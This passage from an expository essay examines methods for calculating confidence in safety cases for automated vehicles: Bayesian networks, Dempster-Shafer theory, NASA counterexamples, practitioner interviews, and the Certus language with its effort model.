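Suppose an ADS detects pedestrians with a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The parent claim is that the ADS will detect the next pedestrian in its path, and detection by either sensor is enough. An assessor is 95% confident that the camera will detect the pedestrian and 90% confident that the lidar will. The diversity rule gives 99.5% confidence in the parent claim, the same as for testing and static analysis.

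However, both sensors depend on light, which fog scatters. The following figures are invented, and much worse than any acceptable vehicle's, but they are consistent with the 95% and the 90%.

| Weather | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Fog | 10% | 41% | 55% | 22.55% |
| Overall | 100% | 5% | 10% | 2.3% |

Within each kind of weather the sensors fail independently, so the diversity rule is correct there. The partition rule then combines the results for clear weather and fog into a confidence of 97.7%. The doubt is 2.3%, more than four times the 0.5% that the assessor would have calculated by assuming independence from the start. Nobody could discover this from separate totals for the camera and the lidar, so the developer has to record which encounters both sensors missed.

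In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend diverse components so that a vehicle depends less on any single learned component. They warn developers not to assume that failures are independent, and recommend using experimental data on how failures correlate where possible. They add that diversity can make a vehicle more complex and easier to attack.

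The partition rule works in this example because the claim concerns a single encounter, which happens either in clear weather or in fog. Many safety claims instead cover several conditions at once. Suppose the parent claim is that the ADS meets its detection target both in clear weather and in fog, and the assessor is 99% confident of the first part and 60% confident of the second. With the same weights, the rule gives 95%. But the claim is true only if both parts are, so confidence in it cannot exceed 60%. The 95% describes how much of the driving the argument covers well, and reporting it as confidence in the claim would badly overstate that confidence.

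### When the dependencies need a network

The fog calculation is a small Bayesian belief network (BBN), a graph of uncertain quantities with probabilities for how each depends on others. Arrows lead from the weather to the camera and to the lidar. A BBN also allows reasoning against the direction of the arrows. If the camera has just missed a pedestrian, the probability of fog rises from 10% to 82%, and the probability that the lidar also misses the pedestrian rises from 10% to 46%.

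Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a BBN for steps whose subclaims depend on each other in more complicated ways, and illustrate it with software testing. Developers use a specification to write both the program and the test oracle, which is the means of deciding whether a test result is correct. A mistake in the specification can therefore cause errors in both, so that the program does the wrong thing and still passes the test.

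In their network, the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. The program has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and a 50% chance if it is not. The oracle also depends on the specification, and the chance of passing the tests depends on the program and the oracle. In a second version, developers start testing only if a review has rated the specification as highly testable, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to reveal whether it is correct. A correct specification has a 95% chance of getting this rating, and an incorrect one has a 20% chance.

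| Probability | Without the review | After a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| A correct program passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| An incorrect program passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| The program is correct if it passes | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| The program is correct if it fails | 59.21% | 36.33% |

(These results require an incorrect program with a faulty oracle to pass about 86% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby print 30%, which would lower the second row to about 14% and 8%.)

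Passing the test raises confidence in the program only from 98.51% to 99.49%. A third of incorrect programs would also pass, so a pass is only about three times as likely from a correct program as from an incorrect one. If a review rates the specification highly, a pass is more than seven times as likely from a correct program. The network thus shows that reviewing the specification is an improvement that takes little effort and that more testing with the same oracle could not replace.

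Bloomfield and Rushby also draw the example as an ordinary argument and average their confidence in its subclaims: 97% for passing the tests, 99% for the specification and 92% for the oracle, which gives 96%. The average is hard to justify because these subclaims do not divide the problem into separate parts. The network handles the relation between them better, but no program can derive the network from the argument, which contains no information about such dependencies, so a person has to think of the arrow from the specification to the oracle. For most steps, Bloomfield and Rushby consider this effort unnecessary and prefer a simple rule or a cautious bound.

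### From confidence to risk

If the top claim needs a number, such as a crash rate, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting that number in the claim and supporting it with evidence. To combine that number with confidence in the claim, they use a formula that they trace to the IAEA's *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2018), a guide for nuclear power plants:

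R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

P(ok) is the confidence that the argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if the argument is correct, and R(not ok) is the risk one would expect without the argument. The earlier formula for a shutdown system, d + p − dp, is the special case in which the system is certain to fail if the claim is wrong.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer claims one fatal crash per billion miles, and an assessor is 95% confident in the case. If the case is wrong, the assessor expects 50 per billion. The overall risk per billion miles is then

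0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 0.95 + 2.5 = 3.45

This is about three and a half times the claimed rate, and 72% of it comes from the 5% doubt. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Fatal crashes per billion miles |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| Claimed rate falls from 1 to 0.1 | 2.60 |
| Confidence rises from 95% to 99% | 1.49 |
| Rate if the case is wrong falls from 50 to 10 | 1.45 |
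| Confidence falls from 95% to 90% | 5.90 |

A tenfold improvement in the claimed rate reduces the overall risk by only a quarter. Even a vehicle that would never crash if the safety case were right would have an overall rate of 2.5 per billion. To bring the total down to 1 per billion, the assessor needs at least 98% confidence, whatever rate the developer claims. A total of 0.1 requires at least 99.8%, and 0.01 requires at least 99.98%. Each further tenfold reduction in the total requires a tenfold reduction in doubt, unless the consequences of being wrong also become less severe.

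Aviation rules, an extreme case, allow no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If regulators presume that any faulty system will fail, they need confidence of at least 1 − 10⁻⁹ that the system has no such fault. Bloomfield and Rushby call this level of confidence "completely implausible" and instead use CBI and bootstrapping over limited periods of operation.

A developer with a very low claimed rate may therefore find it more useful to reduce the damage if the case is wrong than to become more certain of the argument. Lower speeds might do this, as might an emergency brake that does not share the main system's sensors.

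The 3.45 is also an average that no fleet in the example would have, because the true rate is either 1 or 50. At 50 per billion, a fleet would have five fatal crashes on average in its first 100 million miles. If it has none, Bayes' theorem raises confidence in the case from 95% to 99.96%, and the overall rate drops to about 1.02. Those crash-free miles would barely change a suspicion that the true rate is 2 per billion, but that possibility adds little to the overall risk.

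### Who supplies the numbers

People supply almost all of the numbers in this calculation, though some, such as sensor failure rates, can come from records. Experts estimate the probability of each useful claim given its evidence, the probability of each assumption, the weights in a partition and any factor k. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer that assessors reach these figures by consensus. They defend the use of numbers by citing the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on calculated risks while engineers had serious doubts about seals in cold weather.

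Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates easier to reproduce by using the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, see each other's reasoning and revise their figures. They used language models in place of the experts so that others could repeat the procedure and read the reasoning. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and the team found it challenging to quantify confidence, but trying to do so helped to improve the safety case. Similarly, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two reviewers who found it valuable to weigh evidence this way but whose results were "not directly useful".

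Bloomfield and Rushby are also modest about the results. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) they call the ways of calculating confidence from outside the argument "fairly weak", and in their longer paper of that year they say the absolute values "carry little significance". Both remarks predate the new rules, but in 2025 they still emphasise comparisons between arguments over the values themselves. The risk formula, however, needs an absolute value. With the same crash rates as before, the lowest result from the three-subclaim example (0.55) gives an overall risk of 23 per billion miles, and the highest (0.997) gives about 1.1.

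Sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input to see how much the result changes, makes better use of such uncertain figures. In the fog example, halving both sensors' misses in clear weather would lower the doubt only from 2.30% to 2.27%. Halving the lidar's misses in fog would lower it to 1.2%, and keeping the vehicle out of fog would lower it to 0.05%. This ranking would hold even if the invented figures were far off. However, sensitivity analysis cannot reveal a hazard missing from the argument, and changing one input at a time does not show the effect of an expert being too optimistic about all of them.

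An assessor can also start from the crash rate an authority will accept and calculate the confidence it needs. For example, a case might claim a rate of 1 fatal crash per billion miles, with a rate of 50 if the case is wrong. An authority that accepts up to 10 then needs about 82% confidence, so it makes no difference whether the experts say 90% or 97%. If the limit is 3, the authority needs about 96%, so the decision depends on whether confidence is 90% or 97%, which the experts may be unable to distinguish.

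## Counterexamples to twelve ways of calculating confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby check their rules against a study from NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Graydon and Holloway asked whether calculated confidence is trustworthy enough to help decide if a safety-critical system may enter service, and found no strong evidence that it is. A journal article with the same title followed in *Safety Science* in 2017.

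### How the study worked

Graydon and Holloway collected twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five of the methods use Bayesian belief networks (BBNs), six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a closely related approach such as subjective logic, and one uses weighted averages. Most of the papers show their method giving a plausible result for one small argument. This is weak support, because a method that is often wrong can still give a plausible result for one argument, but a single implausible result proves that the method is not reliable in every case.

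Graydon and Holloway began by recomputing the published examples. Two papers had no worked example they could reproduce. In another they found a wrong parameter, and its authors acknowledged the error. They then changed the examples as little as possible and kept the original rules and weights, so that nobody could easily accuse them of misusing a method. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods. The other three were the two without a reproducible example and one that used a network whose statements they did not understand well enough to vary.

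### Belief, plausibility and Dempster's rule

Dempster-Shafer theory lets one assign part of one's belief to a set of possible answers without dividing it among them. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a noisy sensor is pointed at a traffic light, and its data justify a weight of 0.5 on red, 0.1 on yellow, 0.3 on "red or yellow" and 0.1 on "any colour". Belief in red is 0.5, the weight that supports red alone. The plausibility of red is 0.9, because only the 0.1 on yellow counts against it. An ordinary probability would have to divide the 0.3 between red and yellow.

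A safety claim is either true or false, so the weights go to "true", "false" and "uncommitted". In an example that Graydon and Holloway recomputed, a fault tree analysis and a series of tests both support the claim that a hazard is rare enough. For an ADS, the hazard might be a failure of the backup brakes. Dempster's rule multiplies each weight from one source by each weight from the other.

| | Tests: true, 0.5 | Tests: false, 0.2 | Tests: uncommitted, 0.3 |
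|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree: true, 0.7 | 0.35 true | 0.14 conflict | 0.21 true |
| Fault tree: false, 0.1 | 0.05 conflict | 0.02 false | 0.03 false |
| Fault tree: uncommitted, 0.2 | 0.10 true | 0.04 false | 0.06 uncommitted |

The rule discards the two conflicting products, which total 0.19, and divides the remaining products by 0.81 so that they sum to 1. This gives a belief of 0.66 / 0.81 = 0.815, a disbelief of 0.111 and an uncommitted part of 0.074. The plausibility of the claim is 0.889.

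The method runs into trouble when the sources disagree strongly. Graydon and Holloway added operating records in which the hazard occurs far too often, with weights of 0.05 for the claim and 0.9 against it. Dempster's rule then discards 74% of the total weight as conflict, leaving a belief of 0.326, a disbelief of 0.660 and an uncommitted part of 0.014. The combined result has less apparent uncertainty than either body of evidence had alone, even though the two contradict each other and an engineer would want to find out which is wrong.

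### Networks generated from the shape of an argument

Some BBN methods give the network the same structure as the argument. In the method of Denney, Pai and Habli, each source of doubt becomes a node with a confidence level from very low to very high, and confidence in each conclusion is a weighted average of confidence in the nodes below it. Bloomfield and Rushby object that such a network has the complexity of a BBN without its main benefit, the ability to represent dependencies that the argument leaves out.

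The published example concerns a probe that measures an aircraft's airspeed. Graydon and Holloway supposed that the probe had been seen to fail more often than its limit allows. Confidence in the top claim fell from mostly "high" to mostly "medium", because the probe's reliability has only a quarter of the weight in their reconstruction. Confidence in an ADS could likewise still be medium when its camera is known to fail too often, however much the ADS depends on that camera.

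Another network, from a European project called SERENE, derives safety from two nodes, one for how often failures occur and one for how severe they are. One ADS might often scrape kerbs and very rarely kill someone, while another often kills and very rarely scrapes a kerb. If their lists of frequencies and severities are the same, the network gives both vehicles the same result. Graydon and Holloway's two systems have matching lists, although one has about a million times the risk of the other. (They print a factor of 100,000, but the frequencies and severities they list give about a million.) To distinguish the systems, the network would have to pair each frequency with its own severity before adding anything up, as the risk norm of Warg and colleagues does.

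### One weak subclaim among twenty

Averages also hide missing evidence. A Dempster-Shafer method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues uses Dempster's rule to combine evidence for one hazard but averages across hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended its example to 21 hazards, with belief of about 0.8 that each was under control, and got a belief of 0.801 in the top claim. They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, making the proof about one hazard worthless. Belief that this hazard was under control dropped to 0.05, but belief in the top claim dropped only to 0.765. When the proofs were sound but the bad operating records were used, belief in the top claim was 0.777. Ayoub's team rejected an argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with belief. All three versions pass by that standard, since uncertainty never exceeds 0.1.

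Bloomfield and Rushby restate the problem with twenty subclaims. Suppose a safety case for an ADS has one subclaim for each of twenty kinds of encounter. An assessor is 95% confident in nineteen, but only 5% confident that the ADS stops for school buses. The average confidence is 90.5%, but if the top claim requires all twenty subclaims, confidence in it cannot be higher than 5%.

They reply that in Assurance 2.0 the school bus subclaim would fail the logical check, so nobody would go on to calculate the average. This is a good answer to the example and to Graydon and Holloway's main worry, which was that a high total would give people an excuse not to investigate a failed test.

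However, the result now depends on a yes-or-no judgement, and someone has to decide how much confidence counts as yes. If the assessor accepts subclaims at 80% or above, the school bus subclaim stops the whole case at 79%, but at 81% the case goes ahead with an average of 94.3%. Few experts could defend a distinction that fine, yet it determines whether the case has any calculated confidence at all.

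The 80% threshold also needs a justification. If the top claim requires all twenty subclaims and should reach 95% confidence whatever the dependence between them, the doubts in the subclaims can total at most 5%. If that total is divided equally, each subclaim needs 99.75% confidence. With 500 subclaims, each would need 99.99%. The right threshold therefore depends on how many subclaims there are and how they support the top claim, so an assessor has to do some of the calculation before the logical check to know what should pass it.

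Bloomfield and Rushby give no numerical threshold, and their test of whether new information would change the decision does not correspond to any percentage. They also expect the calculation to draw attention to subclaims that are true but less certain than the others, which an average of 94.3% would not do. The assessor would have to look at the twenty separate figures, or use the old product and sum rules as warning signals.

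### Splitting one subclaim into ten

The author of an argument decides how finely to divide it, and with some methods this choice changes the result. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the problem, a claim has two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50%, so the average is 72.5%. If the author replaces the stronger subclaim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average becomes

(10 × 95% + 50%) / 11 = 90.9%

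In an argument about an automated driving system (ADS), the stronger subclaim might be that the vehicle stops for pedestrians, and the weaker one that its backup brakes can stop it. Writing a separate pedestrian subclaim for each of ten types of street would add 18 percentage points to the calculated confidence, even with no new tests or information about the brakes.

Graydon and Holloway found the same effect in Shuichiro Yamamoto's method, which uses weighted averages. It scores claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). A system with nine well-controlled hazards and one badly controlled hazard scored 1.85. After they redefined the nine hazards as one, the same system scored 1.25.

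They also merged hazards in Ayoub's method, but seem to have made a mistake. They report that belief in the top claim falls from 0.765 to 0.079, and that the method would now reject the argument. They appear to have divided the sum for three hazards by the original count of 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555, with an uncertainty of 0.075, so the argument would probably still pass. The method is still sensitive to how people count hazards, but less than the study suggests.

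Bloomfield and Rushby call the splitting example contrived. They argue that arguments divide naturally, and that where there is some choice, confidence in the subclaims will adjust. If a developer divides a test campaign into ten parts, each part justifies less confidence than the whole campaign did.

That is true if all ten campaigns test the same claim, but not if the claim itself is divided into parts. An assessor who is 95% confident that the ADS stops for pedestrians on all ten types of street must be at least 95% confident about each type, because the larger claim implies each of the smaller ones. The average confidence across the ten types must therefore also be at least 95%.

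Their own rule for partitioned subclaims gives a better answer, but the weights must come from each hazard's share of the risk, not the number of boxes in the diagram. If half of the risk comes from pedestrians and half from brake failures, the ten street subclaims share a weight of 0.5, and the result stays at 72.5% however many there are. Graydon and Holloway point out that the papers use equal weights in their examples and give no advice on choosing weights for hazards.

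### A hazard list that nobody believes

One of the BBN methods, by Xingyu Zhao, Dajian Zhang, Minyan Lu and Fuping Zeng, applies a standard network to each step of an argument. Their example is an argument that a system is safe because hazards A and B have been eliminated. For an ADS, hazard A might be failing to detect a pedestrian and hazard B a loss of braking. The conclusion follows only if the list of hazards is complete.

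Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the list. The next table compares the network's results with those of Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, which treats completeness as a sideclaim and multiplies by the confidence in it.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, standard network | Confidence in safety, sideclaim rule |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
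| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% | 0.09% |

(Bloomfield and Rushby print the lowest input as 0.01%, but the NASA report has 0.1%.)

An assessor who is almost certain that hazards are missing would thus remain 86% confident that the vehicle is safe. All three results from the network fit a simple formula:

confidence in safety = 0.90 × (1 − 0.04 × doubt about the list)

The 0.90 is the confidence that the two listed hazards are gone. Complete distrust of the list can lower it by only 3.6 percentage points because of a table of probabilities inside the network. If the list is incomplete but information about the missing hazards is obtainable, the table gives an 80% probability that the premises are adequate. If the information is not obtainable, the probability rises to 100%, which amounts to assuming that undiscoverable hazards are harmless. The method's developers called this table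 "very arbitrary" and wanted experts to discuss it. The example therefore discredits the table and the reuse of a standard network, but not Bayes' theorem.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors would reject the argument in the last row before calculating anything, because nobody could judge its sideclaim true. They raise no such objection when confidence in the sideclaim is 85%, so they apparently think an argument can be sound despite a 15% doubt about the hazard list. Many assessors would not accept that much doubt for a vehicle on public roads.

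Multiplication is more reasonable than the standard network, but for an ADS the result depends heavily on how the sideclaim is worded. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, note that engineers cannot fully specify the surroundings of such systems. If the sideclaim is that the list contains every hazard, confidence in it should be close to zero for every ADS, and multiplying by it would make confidence in safety close to zero too. A more useful sideclaim would be that the missing hazards together add no unreasonable risk. This can be true even if the list is incomplete, and an assessor can support it with evidence such as the rate at which test drives still turn up new hazards.

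### Numbers or ordered levels

Researchers continued to develop Dempster-Shafer methods after the NASA study. One of the twelve methods, by Jérémie Guiochet and colleagues, did not represent disbelief, so evidence against a claim could not enter the calculation. Guiochet later worked on a fuller version. *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) presents a quantitative method and a purely qualitative alternative. An earlier paper, *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions*, had revised the method for obtaining expert opinions.

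Diemert and Weber (2026) describe the inputs in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. For each piece of evidence, an expert chooses one of five decisions, from fully rejectable to fully acceptable, and one of five levels of confidence in that decision. Each step of the argument also needs direct rules, which express how strongly a true subclaim implies that the parent claim is true, and reverse rules, which express how strongly a false subclaim implies that the parent claim is false.

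Suppose that the subclaim is "the backup brakes work" and the parent claim is "the truck can stop after a main brake failure". An expert has a belief of 0.8 and a disbelief of 0.1 in the subclaim, and gives the direct rule a weight of 0.9 and the reverse rule 0.95. Dempster-Shafer theory then gives

belief in the parent = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

disbelief in the parent = 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095

The remaining 0.185 is uncommitted. (These figures are invented.) The reverse rule is useful because it makes evidence against a subclaim count against the parent claim. Without it, evidence that the brakes fail would only reduce support for the parent claim, as if nobody had tested them.

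The qualitative version uses the theory of qualitative capacities, which replaces numbers with levels on an ordered scale. An assessor can then say that one claim deserves more confidence than another without saying how much more. Calculations with these levels typically use the minimum and the maximum instead of multiplication and addition. The next table applies three rules to the earlier counterexamples, with percentages as labels for the levels. Dempster's rule gives the product when the subclaims are independent and all necessary, and the direct rule is certain.

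| Confidence in the subclaims | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty at 95% | 95% | 36% | 95% |
| Nineteen at 95%, one at 5% | 90.5% | 1.9% | 5% |
| One at 95%, one at 50% | 72.5% | 47.5% | 50% |
| Ten at 95%, one at 50% | 90.9% | 30% | 50% |

The minimum reflects the weak subclaim and does not change when someone splits the strong one. In the first row, however, it treats twenty small doubts the same as one. With 500 subclaims it would still be 95%, even if it were almost certain that at least one of them was false. The product takes every doubt into account, but it drops when the author splits a subclaim and leaves each part at 95%. If the parts are independent and the whole deserves 95%, each part should have about 99.5%, which would keep the product at 47.5%.

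Graydon and Holloway found that small doubts could greatly lower the result of a method by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski, which multiplies confidence values. An assessor could be certain or very highly confident that 17 of 20 hazards were under control, and highly confident about the other three, but the method still gave very low confidence in safety. They considered this implausible. The result may be correct if the doubts really are independent, but the method gives much the same result for a system with a hazard known to be uncontrolled, so it is of little help in deciding between the two systems.

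Replacing numbers with levels removes false precision, but it does not determine which rule fits an argument. Both versions also depend on experts for their inputs.

### What would validate a method

Graydon and Holloway accept that a method with known flaws might still do better on average than unaided judgement. Showing this would take experiments or historical data. They propose three tests:

- Different assessors who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results.
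- Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also get similar results.
- Systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents and incidents.

Agreement between assessors is necessary but proves little, since assessors would always agree if a method reported "medium" for every argument. In the splitting examples, the methods violate the requirement that acceptable arguments for the same system get similar results. Only a comparison with accidents and incidents can show that the confidence figure is related to safety.

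The twelve methods had very little such evidence behind them. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge small arguments, some of them twice. A student's two judgements typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 of a step on the scale, and the method's results differed from the students' judgements by 0.7 to 1.1 steps. This is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to tune the method, and the students may have been wrong. In a survey about another of the methods, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, and the other eight were neutral. *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* also relies on a survey of experts for what it calls a preliminary validation. Surveys can show whether people like a method, but the respondents have no record of outcomes to consult either.

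That survey was about a method that rates evidence through a questionnaire, and Graydon and Holloway's counterexample shows that people can approve of a method that gives very inaccurate ratings. The questions about a hazard log cover whether its author and checker are independent, whether there are attendance records for workshops, and whether there is information about the staff's competence. A log written and checked by two engineers known to be incompetent could earn the highest rating, because a record of incompetence is also information about competence. A developer could likewise get the highest rating for an ADS's test images when the people who labelled them are known to be incompetent.

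Graydon and Holloway cite no study that compares calculated confidence with later accidents, and they note that accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 replies rest on probability theory and worked examples, not on outcomes. Still, they have a practical reason for wanting numbers. Rushby (2017) pointed out that the aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and only 26 for Level D. A measure of how much confidence the lighter requirements give up would be useful, but that does not show that any particular measure is accurate.

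A developer of automated vehicles could start comparing confidence with outcomes using subclaims that operation can soon confirm or refute, such as that the vehicle stops for school buses. The developer would record its confidence in each subclaim before launch and later count how many were false. If 95% confidence were justified for each of 100 subclaims, about five should be false. If the errors were independent, 15 or more would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so that many would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Shared causes, such as a bad simulator, would weaken that conclusion. At 99.9% confidence, the developer would need thousands of subclaims to learn much.

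Calculated confidence is also hard to check against accidents because developers repair or drop the claims they have little confidence in, which leaves mostly claims with high figures to be tested in operation. If every deployed system has a calculated confidence between 95% and 99%, even a good method's figures may show hardly any relation to accidents. Researchers would learn more if developers also kept the figures for claims they later rejected or repaired, along with the results of further testing.

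## What confidence assessment costs and what practitioners do

Few developers seem to calculate confidence, so there is little calculated confidence to compare with later accidents. Diemert and Weber (2025) write in *Certus* that quantitative methods appear to have limited use in practice. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners to find out how people judge safety cases instead, in a 2024 study that is also part of Diemert's thesis. All 19 had contributed to real assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases.

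In nineteen interviews, practitioners said they relied mostly on peer review, on raising and answering objections, and on checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. The obstacles they described were extra work, too little guidance, subjective results that are hard to interpret, and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted. The interviews identify practitioners' reasons but don't establish how common each reason is.

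Diemert and Weber give examples of why numerical confidence is hard to interpret. A manager who hears that confidence is 0.93 may ask why that is acceptable and 0.92 is not. Someone else may conclude that the system has a 7% probability of failure, which confuses doubt about a claim with risk. Practitioners also have little reason to trust a tool whose mathematics they can't follow.

Some companies have still used numbers. BlackBerry QNX prepared six assurance cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, each using GSN and a Bayesian belief network (BBN). The cases satisfied the auditors who issued its certificates under IEC 61508 and, from 2013, ISO 26262, but this does not show that the auditors relied on the calculated confidence. For the same product's 2018 certification, the company used eliminative induction, a non-quantitative method that lets people question the structure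 of the argument as well as the evidence. The company found that this seemed to make the case "more honest".

### Peer review and the search for doubts

ISO 26262 requires engineers to review individual documents, an independent reviewer to examine the safety case, and an independent assessor to judge compliance with the whole standard. The more critical the system, the more independent the reviewer of the safety case must be. Reviewers often work from a fixed set of questions. In the iTest method, which Holloway of the NASA study developed with Wasson, reviewers ask whether each step of an argument is properly written, whether its premises and reasoning are acceptable, and whether they are justified in accepting its conclusion.

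Questions like these help less if everyone already believes the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, killing everyone on board. The investigation found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which had turned its safety case into a paperwork exercise.

Eliminative argumentation is meant to counter this bias. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The authors of a case write down every reason they can think of why a claim might be false, then try to remove each one with evidence or a counterargument. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* distinguishes three kinds of defeater, which are easy to find in the earlier argument about detecting pedestrians:

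- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim itself is false, such as a test drive in which the ADS detected a pedestrian too late.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for instance that the people who labelled the test images overlooked some pedestrians.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion may not follow even from good evidence. The test images might contain hardly any children.

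Doubts that nobody can remove stay in the safety case as residual doubts, and decision makers have to judge whether they are acceptable. Diemert reports that doubts found this way delayed the deployment of a high-risk piece of infrastructure in at least one project.

The method works only as well as the search for doubts, or defeaters. People usually find these by brainstorming, and may all overlook the same one. Viger and colleagues, whose work the thesis describes, had generative AI propose defeaters for parts of real assurance cases, and about 25% were useful. Someone has to answer each suggestion before it can affect the case, so bad ones do little harm, but dismissing them takes time.

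### Certus and a cruise control that is switched off

Certus is a small programming language that calculates with words. An assessor gives each piece of evidence one of nine levels of belief: reject, very opposed, opposed, skeptical, uncertain, low, high, very high or certain. The first four mean, to varying degrees, that the claim is probably false. "Low" means a slight belief that the claim is true, though it is easy to misread.

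Each word represents a fuzzy set, a range of numbers with gradual boundaries. In an illustration from the 2025 paper, values from 0.6 to 0.8 count fully as "high", and values within 0.1 of that range count partly. The assessor also writes a rule for each step of the argument.

The thesis demonstrates Certus on an adaptive cruise control (ACC) system, which keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The top claim is that the ACC, while disengaged, does not make the car less safe.

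| Claim | Support or doubt | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hardware interlock blocks the ACC's signals | Failure analysis: certain | No higher than high | High |
| The software does not request braking or engine torque | Code inspection: very high | No higher than low | Low |
| The ACC requests neither while disengaged | The interlock and software claims | Average, rounded towards uncertain | Low |
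| The ACC can affect the car only through braking and torque | No evidence, and a doubt about unintended pathways: low | Invert the doubt, no higher than uncertain | Skeptical |
| The disengaged ACC does not make the car less safe | The claims about requests and pathways | Belief about requests if belief about pathways is at least high, otherwise the lower of the two | Skeptical |

The result is a slight belief that the top claim is false, and the rules make the reason clear. Without evidence about other pathways, belief in the claim about them cannot rise above uncertain, and neither can belief in the top claim. The developer has to investigate how else the ACC might affect the car, since more code inspections would not help.

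Diemert also assessed a nearly identical argument with a BBN and got 0.67 for the top claim, a moderate belief that it is true. Better evidence does not explain this result, because the failure analysis counted as only 0.6 in the BBN, compared with "certain" in Certus. The two results differ mainly because of the claim about pathways. In the BBN, this claim has no supporting evidence and a doubt of 0.20, which leaves a belief of 0.80. The Certus example treats the doubt as slightly more likely true than false, and also limits belief in an unsupported claim. Lowering the doubt in Certus to "skeptical", which is closer to 0.20, would raise the top claim only to "uncertain".

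Describing confidence in words therefore avoids false precision, but assessors still have to decide whether having no serious known doubt about a claim is a reason to believe it. Under Diemert and Weber's more generous 2025 rule, a claim with a single defeater could receive a confidence rating of up to "high" once the defeater had been largely dismissed.

In a case study of a medical ventilator, Diemert used the default rule, an average, for 33 of 66 steps. This rule is convenient, but like the averages in the NASA study, it can hide one failed subclaim among many strong ones. An assessor can write a stricter rule, but has to notice that the step needs one.

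### Where the 13, 14 and 26 hours come from

Since practitioners named extra work as an obstacle, Diemert and Weber built a model in June 2026 to estimate it. Diemert has an interest in the answer, as an employee of a company that develops commercial tools for managing assurance cases. The model compares Certus with a BBN method by Hobbs and Lloyd and with the Dempster-Shafer method of Idmessaoud and colleagues. In simplified form,

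minutes = 0.5 × claims × decisions per claim + 5 × pieces of evidence × ratings per piece

The model's representative argument has 226 claims and 132 pieces of evidence, a size based on six published cases with between 261 and 503 nodes. Diemert and Weber assume that the assessor sets all the parameters for one claim in five. For each of the other claims, the assessor makes a single decision and uses default values for the remaining parameters. In the BBN method, setting all the parameters for a claim takes one decision per subclaim plus two more. Claims have an average of 1.72 subclaims, so the method takes an average of 0.2 × 3.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.54 decisions per claim.

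| Method | Decisions per claim | Hours on claims | Ratings per piece of evidence | Hours on evidence | Total hours | Share spent on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 1.14 | 2.2 | 1 | 11.0 | 13 | 84% |
| BBN | 1.54 | 2.9 | 1 | 11.0 | 14 | 79% |
| Dempster-Shafer | 2.09 | 3.9 | 2 | 22.0 | 26 | 85% |

The totals match the published ones, and the split follows from the formula. At five minutes per rating, judging evidence takes about four fifths or more of each total. Diemert and Weber chose the five minutes by intuition and call the estimates rough illustrations. Certus would take a little over 4 hours at one minute per rating and 68 hours at 30 minutes. Five minutes is plenty of time to check that someone approved a document, but very little to judge whether thousands of test images represent the streets of an ODD.

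The same assumption explains why the Dempster-Shafer method seems to take twice as long. The expert gives each piece of evidence two ratings, and the model assumes five minutes per rating, even though the expert has to read the evidence only once. If both ratings together took five minutes, the total would be 15 hours instead of 26. The model's time estimates are therefore a poor reason to prefer one of the three methods over another.

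(The thesis gives 24 hours for Certus, but its stated inputs lead to 13, so the later figure is the right one. The June paper also has a worst case, in which the assessor writes a separate rule for every combination of belief levels, or 81 rules for two subclaims. It prints 270 hours for this, where the formula gives about 93.)

### A miscounted tree

The model treats an argument as a tree in which every claim has n subclaims, down to the bottom layer. With h layers, the number of claims is

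1 + n + n² + … + n^(h−1) = (n^h − 1) / (n − 1)

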